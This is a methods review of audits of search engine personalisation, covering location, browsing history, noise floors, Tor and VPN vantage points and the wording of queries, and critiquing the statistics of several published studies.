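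The other factor that changed results was the location of the IP address. The researchers sent queries through computers in ten US states and compared the result pages with those from Massachusetts. The average Jaccard index was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. The researchers describe this as a difference of about one result per page, which is too high. Replacing one result in ten lowers the index to 0.82, so an average of 0.91 means one changed result on roughly every second page. The study's figures for result order in this test, 2.12 and 1.94, can't be values of Kendall's tau, which never exceeds 1. DuckDuckGo's results were essentially the same from every location.

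An auditor also has to check which location the search engine assigns to her. When the researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, Google sent British results to nine of them, probably because a database wrongly placed their IP addresses in the UK. The researchers stopped using Amazon's machines for the study.

Browser, operating system, and the age and gender in the account's profile had no measurable effect. Search, click and browsing history had none either. Some accounts entered 100 extra queries a day, chosen to suit a particular age, income or ethnic group. Others also clicked on the matching results, and a third set visited pages on 50 websites popular with the group. In the most direct test, ten accounts each ran 24 news searches a day for 30 days and clicked on their assigned favourite news site whenever it appeared in the top ten. The favourite sites did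 not rise in the rankings.

Hannák and colleagues suggested that search history might influence results only for a short time, in which case the carry-over effect would be its only effect. They noted that longer experiments might show more. Their method could also prove that a feature affected results, but could not rule out effects from other features.

### What the 11.7% means

The study's best-known numbers come from real users, 200 with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, whom the researchers paid to run 80 searches each through a proxy, a computer that relayed their requests. Whenever a participant's browser sent a query, two fresh accounts sent the same query at the same moment as controls. For each position on the page, the researchers calculated how often the participant's result differed from a control's, and subtracted how often the two controls differed from each other.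 This difference averaged 11.7% across all positions on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

The 11.7% figure comes from comparing results position by position, so the share of links that participants gained or lost may have been much smaller. If Google inserts one link at the top of a page and pushes everything else down, all ten positions differ, although nine of the ten links are the same.

Some of Google's 11.7% may also have nothing to do with the users, because participants and control accounts used different versions of the search page. Google's encrypted page refused connections through the proxy, so participants used the unencrypted page while the control accounts used the encrypted one. The Jaccard index was 0.998 for twin browsers in a pilot on the encrypted page, but only 0.95 between the encrypted and unencrypted pages. Hannák and colleagues judged this acceptable because noise caused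 more variation than encryption did. That is true of the order of the links, where tau fell from 0.88 to 0.79, but almost all of the difference in the links themselves came from the type of connection. However, Google said that it switched off some personalisation on the unencrypted page, which would make the figure too low. Bing's 15.8% is not affected by this difference in encryption.

Even so, the results from real users fit those from the artificial accounts. On the most personalised Google pages, most differences concerned location. Participants who searched for a company were often shown its shops in different places, even though all requests reached Google from the proxy's IP address. Google must have had another source for their location. An auditor who uses real or long-standing accounts therefore can't assume that a new IP address will change the location Google uses for them.

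### How results change with distance

Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues (2015), in *Location, Location, Location*, looked at location more closely. They used Google's mobile page, which asks the browser for its GPS position, and supplied positions they chose. To check that this worked, they sent the same queries with one GPS position from 50 machines across the US. The results were 94% identical, so Google was using the GPS position and largely ignoring the IP address.

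The study used 59 positions at three scales:

- 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, about a mile apart
- 22 counties in Ohio, about 100 miles apart
- 22 US states

From each position, the researchers sent two copies of every query at the same moment, so each position had its own control pair. The 240 queries were 33 local terms such as "bank" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics, and the names of 120 politicians.

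For the local terms, 18% to 34% of results varied with location beyond the noise. The differences grew with distance, and the largest increase was between the county and state scales. These percentages come from the Jaccard index, so the share of links replaced was probably somewhat lower. Google Maps entries accounted for only 20% to 30% of the differences, and ordinary links for most of the rest. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise that Kliman-Silver and colleagues were reluctant to call them personalisation.

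The local terms were also much noisier than the others, and the two pages of a control pair often differed substantially. Google Maps entries caused about a quarter of this noise, mostly because one page had a map and the other did not. Generic terms such as "school" were noisier than brand names such as "Starbucks". The near-perfect agreement that Hannák and colleagues measured between twin browsers on Google's desktop page therefore does not carry over to other queries and devices. An auditor has to measure the noise floor for each type of query she studies.

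### Small effects without a control pair

*Mutability of Web Search Engines Results* (Moreno, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Porto, tested seven factors that might change search results on Google, and most of them on Bing too. The queries came from a set of 298, drawn at random from searches that people made on AOL in 2004. The Google tests of time, location and safe search (a filter for explicit content) used all 298 queries. The same tests on Bing used 120, and the other tests used 100.

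The measure was the share of top-ten links that appeared on one page but not on the other:

| Factor | Google | Bing | How Moreno collected the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (seven countries) | 35.7% | 53.7% | API |
| Safe search on or off | 1.2% | 12.4% | API |
| Private or ordinary window | 12% | 4.2% | By hand |
| Browser identification | 12.8% | 10.1% | By hand |
| Users' own cookies | 14.6% | not tested | By students |
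| Users' own Google accounts | 16.4% | not tested | By students |

None of these experiments included a control pair. Moreno never entered the same query twice under identical conditions at the same time, so the table shows the effect of each factor plus an unknown amount of noise.

The other rows help to estimate the noise. Turning safe search on changed only 1.2% of Google's links, so the noise in pages from Google's API can't have been much higher than that. Location therefore caused almost all of the 35.7% change attributed to it, at least for the API. Bing's 53.7% for location is also far above its 12.4% for safe search. Both location figures are averages over countries as different as Germany, China and Brazil, which explains why they are so much larger than the differences between US states.

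The 12% for private windows is much less convincing. Moreno disabled cookies and stayed logged out in both windows, which left very little for a private window to change. The two windows were in effect a control pair, so the 12% is probably close to the noise floor for Google pages collected by hand. The 12.8% for browser identification supports this, because Hannák and colleagues had found no effect of the browser. In Moreno's experiment on time, a three-day wait changed at most 10.5% of Google's links on average, although those pages came from the API.

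If the noise was about 12%, then cookies added less than three percentage points and Google accounts about four. In both of these classroom experiments, groups of 7 to 12 students entered the same 20 queries in the same order from one network. The students did not wait 11 minutes between queries, but since they all used the same order, any carry-over between queries should have affected them similarly. The thesis ranks login and cookies just behind location and time in their influence on results. Running a second browser with the same settings in each session would have shown whether that ranking is right.

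### Months of browsing before an election

*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* followed 150 artificial users from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021, whereas Hannák and colleagues had built up histories for 30 days. The longer period included the election, the attack on the Capitol and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. The users appeared to be in 25 US cities, with two Democrats, two Republicans and two users without a party in each. They connected through home internet addresses without logging in, and each had its own browser fingerprint so that websites could recognise it.

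Every day the users visited popular websites and ran ordinary searches. Each partisan user also had ten favourite sites, drawn from a list of 100 that supporters of its party often linked to on Twitter. It visited three to five of them a day and ran three to nine partisan searches. Then all 150 users entered the same election queries, such as "illegal ballots", taken from Google's lists of trending searches.

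The average Jaccard index between any two users' pages is 0.58, but the main analysis has no pair of identical users to compare this with. The figure therefore includes differences between cities, histories and browsers as well as noise, so it isn't a measure of how much Google personalises results.

The study's other findings do not depend on a noise floor in the same way. The more often users had visited their favourite sites, the more of those sites appeared on their results pages. The researchers had assigned the favourites at random, so noise alone would not favour the sites a particular user had visited. The finding also held when they allowed for a trend over time. It is the clearest evidence in these experiments that Google used the browsing history of people who were not logged in.

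This did not produce a partisan bubble, since Democrats and Republicans in the same kind of city got results with about the same political leaning. The familiar sites that moved up were mostly large and fairly centrist, and strongly partisan sites almost never reached the first page. But whatever their own politics, users in Democratic cities got more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed users local news sites.

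An auditor who uses anonymous identities to count how often a popular newspaper appears might therefore underestimate how often it appears for its regular readers. Her estimate of the results' average political leaning would depend less on history, but it could be wrong if all her addresses were in one city.

### The wording of the query

All of these experiments gave every identity the same queries. That is the right way to isolate personalisation, but people with different views may type different words. Kliman-Silver and colleagues' controversial queries included both "Is Global Warming Real" and "Man Made Global Warming Hoax". Two people who chose these different wordings could get very different pages even without personalisation.

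*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) cites research showing that people put their existing opinions into their queries, sometimes clearly enough to reveal their political beliefs. It therefore treats query wording and search history as separate ways that users' attitudes could influence results. *It matters how you google it* (Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, 2024) also compares the effect of users' choice of query with that of algorithmic personalisation. It calls the query the most influential choice users make, and one that researchers often overlook. It uses agent-based testing, which is the same as a sockpuppet audit under the definition in *Algorithm Auditing at a Large Scale* (2021).

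An experiment can separate the two influences by combining every wording with every history. Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy have different browsing histories and word their queries differently, and the auditor measures the share of results that favour the policy (the numbers are invented):

| | Supporters' wording | Opponents' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' history | 60% | 40% |
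| Opponents' history | 58% | 38% |

In real life, supporters see 60% and opponents 38%, a gap of 22 points. History accounts for 2 points and wording for 20. An audit that gave both groups the same query would report a gap of 2 points, which measures personalisation correctly but misses most of the difference in what the two groups see.

The auditor can also make the reverse mistake. If she lets each artificial user search in its own words and attributes the whole gap to the algorithm, she will report 22 points of personalisation when there are only 2. The combined experiment avoids both errors but requires more identities, since each of the four cells needs its own control pair. She also needs to take the wordings from people who hold the views in question. If she invents them, the 20 points may reflect her idea of how opponents search more than how they actually search.

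### Searches about Israel and Palestine

The most recent of these experiments reports more tailoring than earlier work. In spring 2024, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, sent bots to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo with 27 queries about the Israel–Palestine conflict and 27 on general topics such as "how to tie a tie". They added features to the bots in three steps:

1. The first bots differed only in location. They used addresses in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York.
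2. The next bots also had their browsers set to the main language of the place: Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English.
3. The last bots had a browsing history as well. Before searching, they visited 20 news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as films and health.

Several bots with the same settings searched from each place at the same time, and the differences between their results set the noise floor. The measure of difference was one minus rank-biased overlap, with $p$ set to 0.7 so that the top few results counted most.

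Damião and colleagues conclude that location, language and browsing history all influence results, especially for queries about the conflict. The statistical tests in their appendix support only part of this. When the bots differed only in location, Google's results did not differ significantly between places. The p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if location had no effect) were 0.33 for general queries and 0.14 for queries about the conflict, even before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. When the bots also differed in language, the differences between places were highly significant for both kinds of query.

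Damião and colleagues found that adding a browsing history to bots that already varied by location and language made no detectable difference on Google (p = 0.85 for general queries and 0.91 for queries about the conflict). Bots with a history did differ significantly from bots that varied only by location, but so did bots with the local language and no history. The increase in variation therefore came with the language setting, and this comparison gives no reason to attribute any of it to browsing history.

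The evidence that search engines tailored results more for the conflict queries is also weak. The averages suggest more tailoring, but among bots in different places, the difference between the two kinds of query was not statistically significant after correction on any of the three search engines at any of the three steps.

This doesn't prove that history has no effect, because the test could easily have missed a moderate one. The bots with a history had only 20 pages of it, and they entered only 10 queries of each kind. The researchers had deliberately picked the 10 for which the simpler bots showed the smallest differences between places.

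DuckDuckGo's results changed clearly when only the location changed. Hannák and colleagues found no such effect in 2012–13, but they compared US states, not countries. DuckDuckGo states that it gives geographical results without using the visitor's exact location, so results that vary with location do not contradict its policy.

The researchers also had ChatGPT and paid workers rate news articles from the results as favouring Israel, Palestine or neither. The balance varied with the bots' location, and on Google and DuckDuckGo the top three results contained a smaller share of pro-Palestinian articles than the results as a whole. The two sets of ratings often disagreed, and ChatGPT rated many more articles as neutral than the workers did, so the differences between locations are more informative than the balance measured in any one location.

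### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when a Jaccard index is converted into the share of results replaced, which puts the results on a similar scale. Moving between US states changed about 5% of Google's links in 2012–13, and moving between countries changed 36% in 2021. Any two users in the election study differed in about 27% of the domains on their pages, but that includes noise. These figures compare different things, so they can all be correct.

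The choice of queries matters at least as much. Kliman-Silver and colleagues used one method throughout, yet location changed almost none of the results for politicians and a third of the results for some local searches. An average across queries therefore depends on how many of each kind are included. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, also found that personalisation varied with the type of query, the participant and the date.

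The disagreement about history is harder to explain. The amount of history alone does not account for it. In the 2012–13 experiment, the ranking of an account's favourite news site did not change even when the account clicked on it up to 720 times in 30 days, whereas the partisan users of 2020 spread a few visits a day over ten sites. Google may have started to use browsing history more in the meantime. The election study offers another possible reason why it found more personalisation than some earlier work, which is that so many sites were covering the election that Google had plenty of suitable pages to choose from. Its test was also more sensitive to small effects, because it counted familiar sites across 150 users and several months, while most earlier tests checked only whether whole pages differed by more than the noise. No experiment has tested these explanations one at a time.

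Location has the most consistent effect on search results, though the size of the effect depends on the query and the distance between locations. A user's history seems to have a smaller effect, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one study of an unusual period. An auditor who sends anonymous queries should therefore focus mainly on matching the places and languages of the users she wants to describe.

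### Known biases and how to control them

The effect sizes below come from particular search engines, queries and years, and have probably changed since. The controls an auditor needs depend on her question. For example, she needs to hold location fixed to test the effect of browsing history, but vary it to estimate what a whole country sees.

| Cause | Size | Date of data | Study | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
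| Previous query (carry-over) | About 3 of 10 results in one example on Google; none found on Bing | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Wait at least 11 minutes, or use a new identity for each query |
| Location, between US states | About 5% of links on Google, 7% on Bing | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Send all queries from one place |
| Location, local queries | 18–34% of results on Google | Published 2015 | Kliman-Silver and colleagues | Give every browser the same GPS position |
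| Location, between countries | 35.7% of links on Google, 53.7% on Bing, noise included | 2021 | Moreno | Use one country, or report countries separately |
| Browser language | Clear differences on Google when combined with location; not measured alone | 2024 | Damião and colleagues | Set the same language in every browser |
| Login | Order only on Google; links and order on Bing | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Log out and clear cookies |
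| Browsing history | No effect found over 30 days | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Start each identity with an empty browser |
| Browsing history | More of the sites a user had visited before | 2020–21 | Election study | Start each identity with an empty browser and a new address |
| Time | Up to 10.5% of links on Google and 22.8% on Bing over three days | 2021 | Moreno | Send all queries at the same moment |
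| Data centre | Seen but not measured | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Send all queries to one server address |
| A/B tests and other noise | Almost no change in links on Google's desktop page, but tau of 0.88 for their order | 2012–13 | Hannák and colleagues | Run control pairs and subtract their difference |

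## Anonymous queries from many places and through Tor

To learn what people see in several cities, an auditor has to send queries from each of them. She can place machines there, rent IP addresses from a company, or use Tor. Each method gives her anonymous identities in many places, but also introduces its own differences into the results.

### Bobble: real queries from some 300 machines

*Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2014) describes a Chrome extension that showed people how their Google results differed from those of others. Whenever a user searched, Bobble sent the query to a central server. Machines around the world then entered it into Google without signing in and without a cookie that Google could track. Over 300 machines were used, some belonging to other users and the rest to PlanetLab, a research computer network. Between January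 and October 2012, Bobble collected 100,451 queries, all typed by users for their own purposes.

To separate the effect of a user's history from that of her location, the researchers needed to repeat her search anonymously from the same place. They could not do this in her own browser without signing her out and deleting her cookies, so they used the nearest PlanetLab machine. To find out how near it had to be, they first entered 1,000 popular search terms twice in a row on each of 308 machines. Only 8 to 13 of the 1,000 terms gave different results the second time, which is the study's noise floor. They then compared machines in the same country at various distances. Results from two machines matched as well as repeated results from one machine only if the two were within 50 km of each other.

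The researchers therefore kept only the 76,307 queries from users within 50 km of a PlanetLab machine. That limit suits queries like the popular terms they tested, but it is too loose for local ones. Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that results for terms such as "bank" varied even between voting districts a mile apart.

### Why 98% says little about the size of the differences

The study's headline result is that 97.76% of queries produced at least one different set of results somewhere in the world. This sounds like a far larger effect than the controlled experiments found. But the chance of at least one difference rises with the number of machines, even if location has no effect at all. If noise changes the page on a given machine with probability $q$, and the machines are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ machines returns a different page is

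$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The table applies this to the range of noise that Xing and colleagues measured.

| Machines per query | Noise of 0.8% | Noise of 1% | Noise of 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 26% | 32% |
| 100 | 55% | 63% | 73% |
| 300 | 91% | 95% | 98% |

If every query had reached 300 machines, noise at the top of the measured range would have been enough to produce the 98% figure. Xing and colleagues write only that each query went to "a subset" of the machines. Their chart of the number of different result sets per query extends to 40, which suggests that some queries reached at least about 40 machines. With 40 machines and 1% noise, about a third of queries would show a difference by chance, so noise would not explain most of the 98%.

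Location is an obvious possible cause of the differences, since the machines were in many countries. Data centres are another, and the researchers tested them by sending 23,362 queries both to google.com and to one fixed Google address. Using the fixed address reduced the number of different result sets per query, so data centres did contribute. About 98% of queries still produced at least one difference, but this figure has the same weakness as the original figure.

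Xing and colleagues also leave unclear how much two pages had to differ to count as different. They write in one place that they ignore the order of results, and in another that they compare each result's rank, title and address. An auditor with many vantage points should instead report the average difference between pairs of machines, minus the noise floor. Adding machines makes this estimate more precise without raising it.

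Bobble's comparison between a user and the nearest anonymous machine avoids this problem because it involves only one pair of pages per query. The two pages differed for 64% of queries from signed-in users and 59% of queries from signed-out users, far above the noise floor of about 1%. Xing and colleagues attribute this to users' profiles, which is possible even for the signed-out users, since they still had cookies. But Bobble's machines only checked the server for new queries periodically, so the anonymous copy could run some time after the original. The noise floor comes from searches run back to back, so it does not include changes during that delay. A user's previous query could also have affected her results.

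When Xing and colleagues compared the pages position by position, as Hannák and colleagues had done, 28.6% of the results differed, against 11.7% in the earlier study. They suggest that people's own queries are more closely related to their past searches than a fixed list of queries is. If they are right, audits with fixed lists underestimate personalisation. But some of the gap probably comes from the delay, because Hannák and colleagues ran their controls at the same moment as the participant's search.

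### How Tor gives a query a new address

PlanetLab was open to researchers, but Tor is open to anyone and needs no machines abroad. A request passes through it in four steps, which Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, describe in more detail:

1. The Tor software on the user's computer downloads a directory of relays and chooses a path through them, usually of three relays. This path is a circuit.
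2. The software encrypts the request in layers and sends it to the guard relay at the start of the circuit. The guard relay sees the user's address, but not which site she wants to reach.
3. The guard relay removes one layer of encryption and passes the request to a middle relay, which removes another and passes it on to the exit relay.
4. The exit relay removes the last layer and connects to the site. The site sees the exit relay's address, and the exit relay does not know the user's.

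A new circuit usually ends at a different exit relay, which gives the auditor a new address. Tor Browser, the modified version of Firefox that most people use for Tor, builds one circuit for each site in the address bar, so ten Google searches in a row would normally come from the same address. The auditor has to request a new circuit between queries. Tor Browser's "New Identity" command does this and also deletes cookies. Another command changes the circuit but keeps the cookies, so an auditor who uses it may appear to Google as one browser that keeps moving between countries.

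Tor Browser also makes its users look alike. It gives sites standard values for details such as the time zone and window size, which could otherwise form a fingerprint. This helps the auditor, because her identities will not differ by device. But she will still not look like an ordinary visitor, because the addresses of Tor's exit relays are public and sites can easily recognise Tor traffic. In *Against a personalisation of the self* (2017), the artist and researcher Renée Ridgway concludes that leaving Google's personalisation for Tor had put her in another group, all Tor users.

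### What an auditor assumes when she changes circuits

An auditor who treats 100 new Tor circuits as 100 anonymous visitors assumes that the exit relays are independent of one another and in countries that suit her question. She also assumes that other people's use of an exit relay does not affect her results, and that the platform gives Tor visitors its ordinary pages.

Queries sent through Tor are not fully independent, because Tor sends more traffic through relays with more capacity, so some exits recur. In early 2018, Mani and colleagues ran six exit relays that together had between 1.5% and 2.4% of the network's exit capacity, an average of about 0.25% to 0.4% each. If every exit had 0.25%, there would be 400 exits. A hundred random circuits would reach about 89 different exits, and a thousand would reach about 367. Exits of unequal size would produce more repeats. One operator can also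 run several relays, as Mani and colleagues did, perhaps in the same building. The auditor should therefore record the exit's address with every query and calculate her effective sample size from the number of different addresses.

Tor chooses exits by capacity, not by where a search engine's users live, so a pooled sample mixes countries in proportions that match no real population. How much this matters depends on the topic. *The different worlds of Google* (von Nordheim and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's results on conspiracy theories in 12 countries and found that their quality varied with country and language. The auditor can restrict Tor to exits in one country, but this leaves her fewer addresses. She also has to set the browser's language to match, since Damião and colleagues found clear differences on Google when language varied along with location.

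A database may also give the wrong country for an address. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, tested this for commercial VPNs, which pass a customer's traffic through a server in a country she chooses. They used four providers in 14 countries and checked every server address in two ways. A location database had to match the advertised country, and a signal from a test device in the same city had to come back in under a millisecond. Of 221 addresses, 24 failed the database check and another 24 failed the signal check. Some of these 48 may have been in the right country, because the researchers preferred to discard too many addresses rather than too few.

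Even with the remaining 173 addresses, Singh and colleagues found that different VPN providers in the same country led to different copies of the same website, partly because the providers used their own systems to look up site addresses. The study examined which servers respond and did not compare search results. But Tor exits also look up site addresses themselves, so two exits in one country could plausibly reach different data centres of a search engine. An auditor should use several exits, or several VPN providers, in each country before attributing a difference to the country.

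The numbers in Mani and colleagues' study allow a rough estimate of how often other people visit Google through the same Tor exit. Tor carried about 2 billion connections a day, and about 5% of them were the first on a new circuit, which usually means a visit to a new site. About 2.4% of these visits went to Google's sites, which makes around 2.5 million a day. An exit with 0.25% of Tor's capacity would have carried about 6,000 of them, or roughly one every 14 seconds.

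Mani and colleagues did not study whether this traffic changes the results of the next visitor. An auditor could test this by comparing pairs of clean browsers that share an exit with pairs on different exits in the same country. If the pairs that share an exit get more similar results, the address itself influences the results. The traffic also makes the address look like a bot's, which can prevent the auditor from getting any results.

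**Ordinary pages.** In *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019), Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues visited 5,000 popular websites from a university, a home, an Amazon data centre and Tor. They started all four visits to a site within a second of one another, and repeated the set five times with each of three browser configurations. About 12% of the pages they reached through Tor contained a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from bots, compared with about 8% elsewhere.

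Besides the gap of four points, Tor caused other failures. About 20% of Tor visits timed out before the page loaded, against 9% to 13% from the other locations. Without Tor, the researchers loaded the same number of pages from every location in 68% of their comparisons. With Tor included, this fell to 46%. Tor is slow, so not all failures are a sign of discrimination. In total, 30% of visits through Tor failed, but so did 29% of visits from the home, which had weaker equipment.

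The study used an ordinary browser over Tor and covered websites in general. Search engines seem to be stricter. When Tor Browser changed its default search engine in 2015, the Tor Project said that the new one offered Google results "without CAPTCHAs or bans". An auditor who queries Google through Tor should therefore report how many exits returned a results page and which countries those exits were in. If Google blocks the busiest exits, the sample comes only from the others.

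### Google compared with Startpage over Tor

Startpage is a search engine that fetches results from Google without telling Google who is searching. Several researchers have used it over Tor to get unpersonalised results, and report much larger differences than the controlled experiments did.

*You can't see what you can't see* (Lai and Luczak-Roesch, 2019) describes an earlier experiment of this kind by Salehi, Du and Ashman, who studied academic searches in 2015. On average, only 53% of results appeared in both the personalised search and the search through Startpage and Tor, which is a Jaccard index of about 0.36 for two lists of ten. In Moreno's tests, Google pages from different countries still shared about 64% of their links.

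Lai and Luczak-Roesch used the same method with 30 public officials in New Zealand. Each official entered two work-related queries, one that they had searched for before and one that they believed was new. The researchers ran every query in three ways at the same time:

- on the official's work computer, with Google
- on a new virtual machine (a simulated computer with no history), also with Google
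- with Startpage over Tor

The officials then rated each result as relevant, maybe relevant or not relevant. Of the relevant results from Startpage over Tor, 16.7% were missing from the official's own results page for the first query and 20.3% for the second. The paper's claim that personalisation may hide up to 20% of relevant information comes from these figures.

The results from the virtual machine show that this claim is too strong. Its search used Google in the same country but without the official's history, and only 7.3% and 6% of its relevant results were missing from the official's own page. The rank-biased overlap between these two pages reached almost 0.8 when the measure gave weight to the whole page. The overlap between the page from Startpage over Tor and either of these pages never reached 0.4, so it was very different even from the virtual machine's page, although neither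 search used the official's history.

Searching with Startpage over Tor changes the search engine and the location as well as the identity. Google does not receive the exit relay's address, because Startpage sends the request. The table lists the searches an auditor would need to separate the effects of these three changes.

| Search | User's history | Address that Google sees | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
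| Own browser | Yes | User's | Google |
| Clean browser | No | User's | Google |
| Clean browser over Tor | No | Exit relay's | Google |
| Startpage without Tor | No | Startpage's | Startpage |
| Startpage over Tor | No | Startpage's | Startpage |

The difference between results in the user's own browser and in a clean browser comes closest to measuring the effect of history. Comparing clean browsers with and without Tor isolates the effect of changing the address, and comparing Startpage with and without Tor shows whether Startpage itself responds to the visitor's address. Each search also needs a duplicate to measure the noise. Lai and Luczak-Roesch had no duplicates, so even their 6% to 7.3% includes noise and any effect of the different browser and operating system.

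The officials' ratings add more uncertainty. When the same link appeared on two of an official's pages, the official rated it differently 16% to 20% of the time. Startpage's results were also not clearly better than the officials' own. For the second query, the officials rated an average of 6.2 of Startpage's ten results as relevant, compared with 6.6 on their own pages. Someone who searched only with Startpage would therefore also have missed relevant results that Google returned. Whenever two search engines return good but different results, each will seem to hide relevant results that the other shows.

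Ridgway ran into the same difficulty when she experimented on herself. In October and November 2015 she searched for 15 terms from art and media theory, such as "post digital", on two computers in her office in Copenhagen. She let Google personalise everything on an Apple laptop and used Tor Browser on an old PC. Each computer showed links that the other did not, and the links they shared were in a different order. She followed the results for dozens of pages, and the differences grew further down.

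Ridgway discovered only while looking into the differences that Tor Browser had switched its default search engine from Startpage to Disconnect Search. Disconnect delivered Google results at the time, but it also inserted advertisements, which changed the number of results per page. It later switched to Bing's results, and in 2016 Tor Browser made DuckDuckGo its default. An auditor who repeated the experiment a year later with the default settings would have been comparing Google with another company's search engine. Auditors should check before each round which search engine they are using and where it gets its results.

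Many of Ridgway's results also concerned the Danish postal service, because several of her terms began with "post". A search engine might show these links to anyone in Copenhagen, whatever their history.

### Clean browsers in data centres

Other auditors reduce the influence of place and time without using Tor. *Google chemtrails* (Ballatore, 2015) proposes a method for measuring how search engines present a topic that reduces the bias from any one location or moment. Ballatore applied it to 15 conspiracy theories and classified the results by type of content and ideological bias.

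*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes a system for large-scale collection of the results a default user sees. The researchers rented machines from Amazon and installed a browser extension that searches roughly as a person would, typing the query, scrolling down the page and clicking through to further results, including news, images and videos. After each query, the extension deletes the cookies, cache and other stored data. Between February 2020 and May 2021, the team used the system for 15 data collections, with up to 720 automated browsers in six Amazon regions.

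All browsers start a query in the same minute and begin a new one every seven minutes. In the later versions, each browser also moves to a different search engine after every query. With six engines, it returns to the same one after 42 minutes, well beyond the ten minutes that Hannák and colleagues measured for the carry-over effect. Rotation also helps the auditor tell differences between the engines from differences between the machines' addresses, which would be impossible if one machine always used Google and another always used Bing. When a machine fails, rotation spreads the gaps in the data evenly across the engines.

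Ulloa and colleagues measured success by coverage, the share of browsers that saved at least one results page for a query. Coverage was above 80% in most of their collections, but some gaps were systematic. In October 2020, coverage of Google's main results was 99% in Firefox and 30% in Chrome, partly because Google recognised the automated Chrome browsers more often. Yandex, a Russian search engine, limited the number of text and news searches per address, so the team collected only its first page of results. Search engines also changed some queries. One corrected "protesta", Spanish for protest, to "protestant". An auditor should therefore save the query shown on the results page as well as the one she entered.

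The data also represent fewer places than the number of browsers suggests, because the 720 browsers were in only six regions. All had data-centre addresses, which ordinary users rarely have. Jueckstock and colleagues found that some third-party content on websites, such as embedded frames, consistently failed to appear on their Amazon machine, although the overall differences were modest. They saw little advantage in a home connection over a university one. An auditor who uses cloud machines could check her results with a few university or home connections.

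The same team used this approach to search for conspiracy theories such as "flat earth" from the UK, California and Ohio. Input, a technology news site, reported that results differed immensely between search engines but not materially between locations. This is more consistent with the results of von Nordheim and colleagues than it may seem, because all three places are English-speaking.

### Four search engines from 32 places

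Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+*, used addresses of home internet connections instead. They monitored Google, Bing, Yandex and the small British search engine Mojeek from four places in each of eight European countries. Every search came from a clean browser with no account, through a proxy that gave it an address in the right region. The 3,766 queries expressed either a neutral view, such as "gay rights", or a negative one, such as "gay agenda". The team ran them all three times and collected over 1.5 million results. The paper describes this as three months of monitoring, but its dates, 19 April to 11 June 2024, cover less than eight weeks, and three rounds in that time show little about how results change.

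The analysis covers the 561,317 results from the UK, Germany and France, because NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, had ratings for those countries' languages. The first page of results had an average of 0.1 links to low-credibility sites on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek. Rönnback and colleagues conclude that the choice of search engine matters most, followed by whether the query is negative, and that location and language matter much less.

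The evidence for the search engines is strong because all four received the same queries from the same places. For queries about topics, negative wording raised the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation from 2% to 14% on Yandex, from 3% to 9% on Mojeek, and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google.

The evidence on location is weaker. Each country had its own queries in its own language, so a comparison between countries mixes the effects of location, query and language, which could partly cancel out. Comparing London with Belfast, or Berlin with Munich, would isolate location better. Differences between places also may not show up in average ratings, because two cities can get different newspapers with equally high ratings.

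The figures for each country also combine all four search engines, although hardly anyone uses Mojeek. Their simple average is 1.3 links to low-credibility sites per page. Rönnback and colleagues put the European market shares of Bing and Yandex at about 4% each. If Google had the other 92%, weighting each engine's average by its market share would give 0.92 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 1.9, or about 0.36 links per page. Only the weighted average approximates what a typical search from a clean browser would return.

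## Accounts trained to behave like particular users

Fresh anonymous identities are less useful for auditing feeds than for auditing search. They show only the platform's initial recommendations, which change as soon as the user starts watching. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens on TikTok. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 videos from the search results, and then watched every cooking video in its feed. Of the next 200 videos in the feed, 89 were about cooking (44.5%). An account that skipped every video got 17 cooking videos (8.5%).

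At any moment, few people see the feed a platform shows new accounts before adapting to them. If accounts stay active for three years on average and the feed adapts within a day, only about one active account in a thousand is in its first day. An audit that keeps switching to new identities measures the first-day feed very precisely but provides little information about what other accounts see.

### When the newcomer is the right user to study

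Sometimes the auditor wants to study the platform's starting guess about a user. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) is a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where parents fear that the site leads their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Part of the study examined what YouTube offers people there before it has any data about them.

The researchers opened YouTube's home page with 232 fresh identities in Bishkek, the capital, and 232 in Kochkor, a village where hardly anyone is a native Russian speaker. They set each identity's browser language to Kyrgyz, recorded the top six videos, and never used the identity again. In Bishkek, YouTube recommended about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones. The mix in Kochkor was not detectably different, although mostly Kyrgyz recommendations would have matched local language use.

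The study used 464 identities, but all the requests from each place went through one public access point, so the comparison between the two places covers only two network locations. The statistical model further weakens the comparison by counting every video as an independent observation, and YouTube may have placed the village's connection in the capital. The study still shows that a new user in a Kyrgyz-speaking village can get a home page with as much Russian as Kyrgyz.

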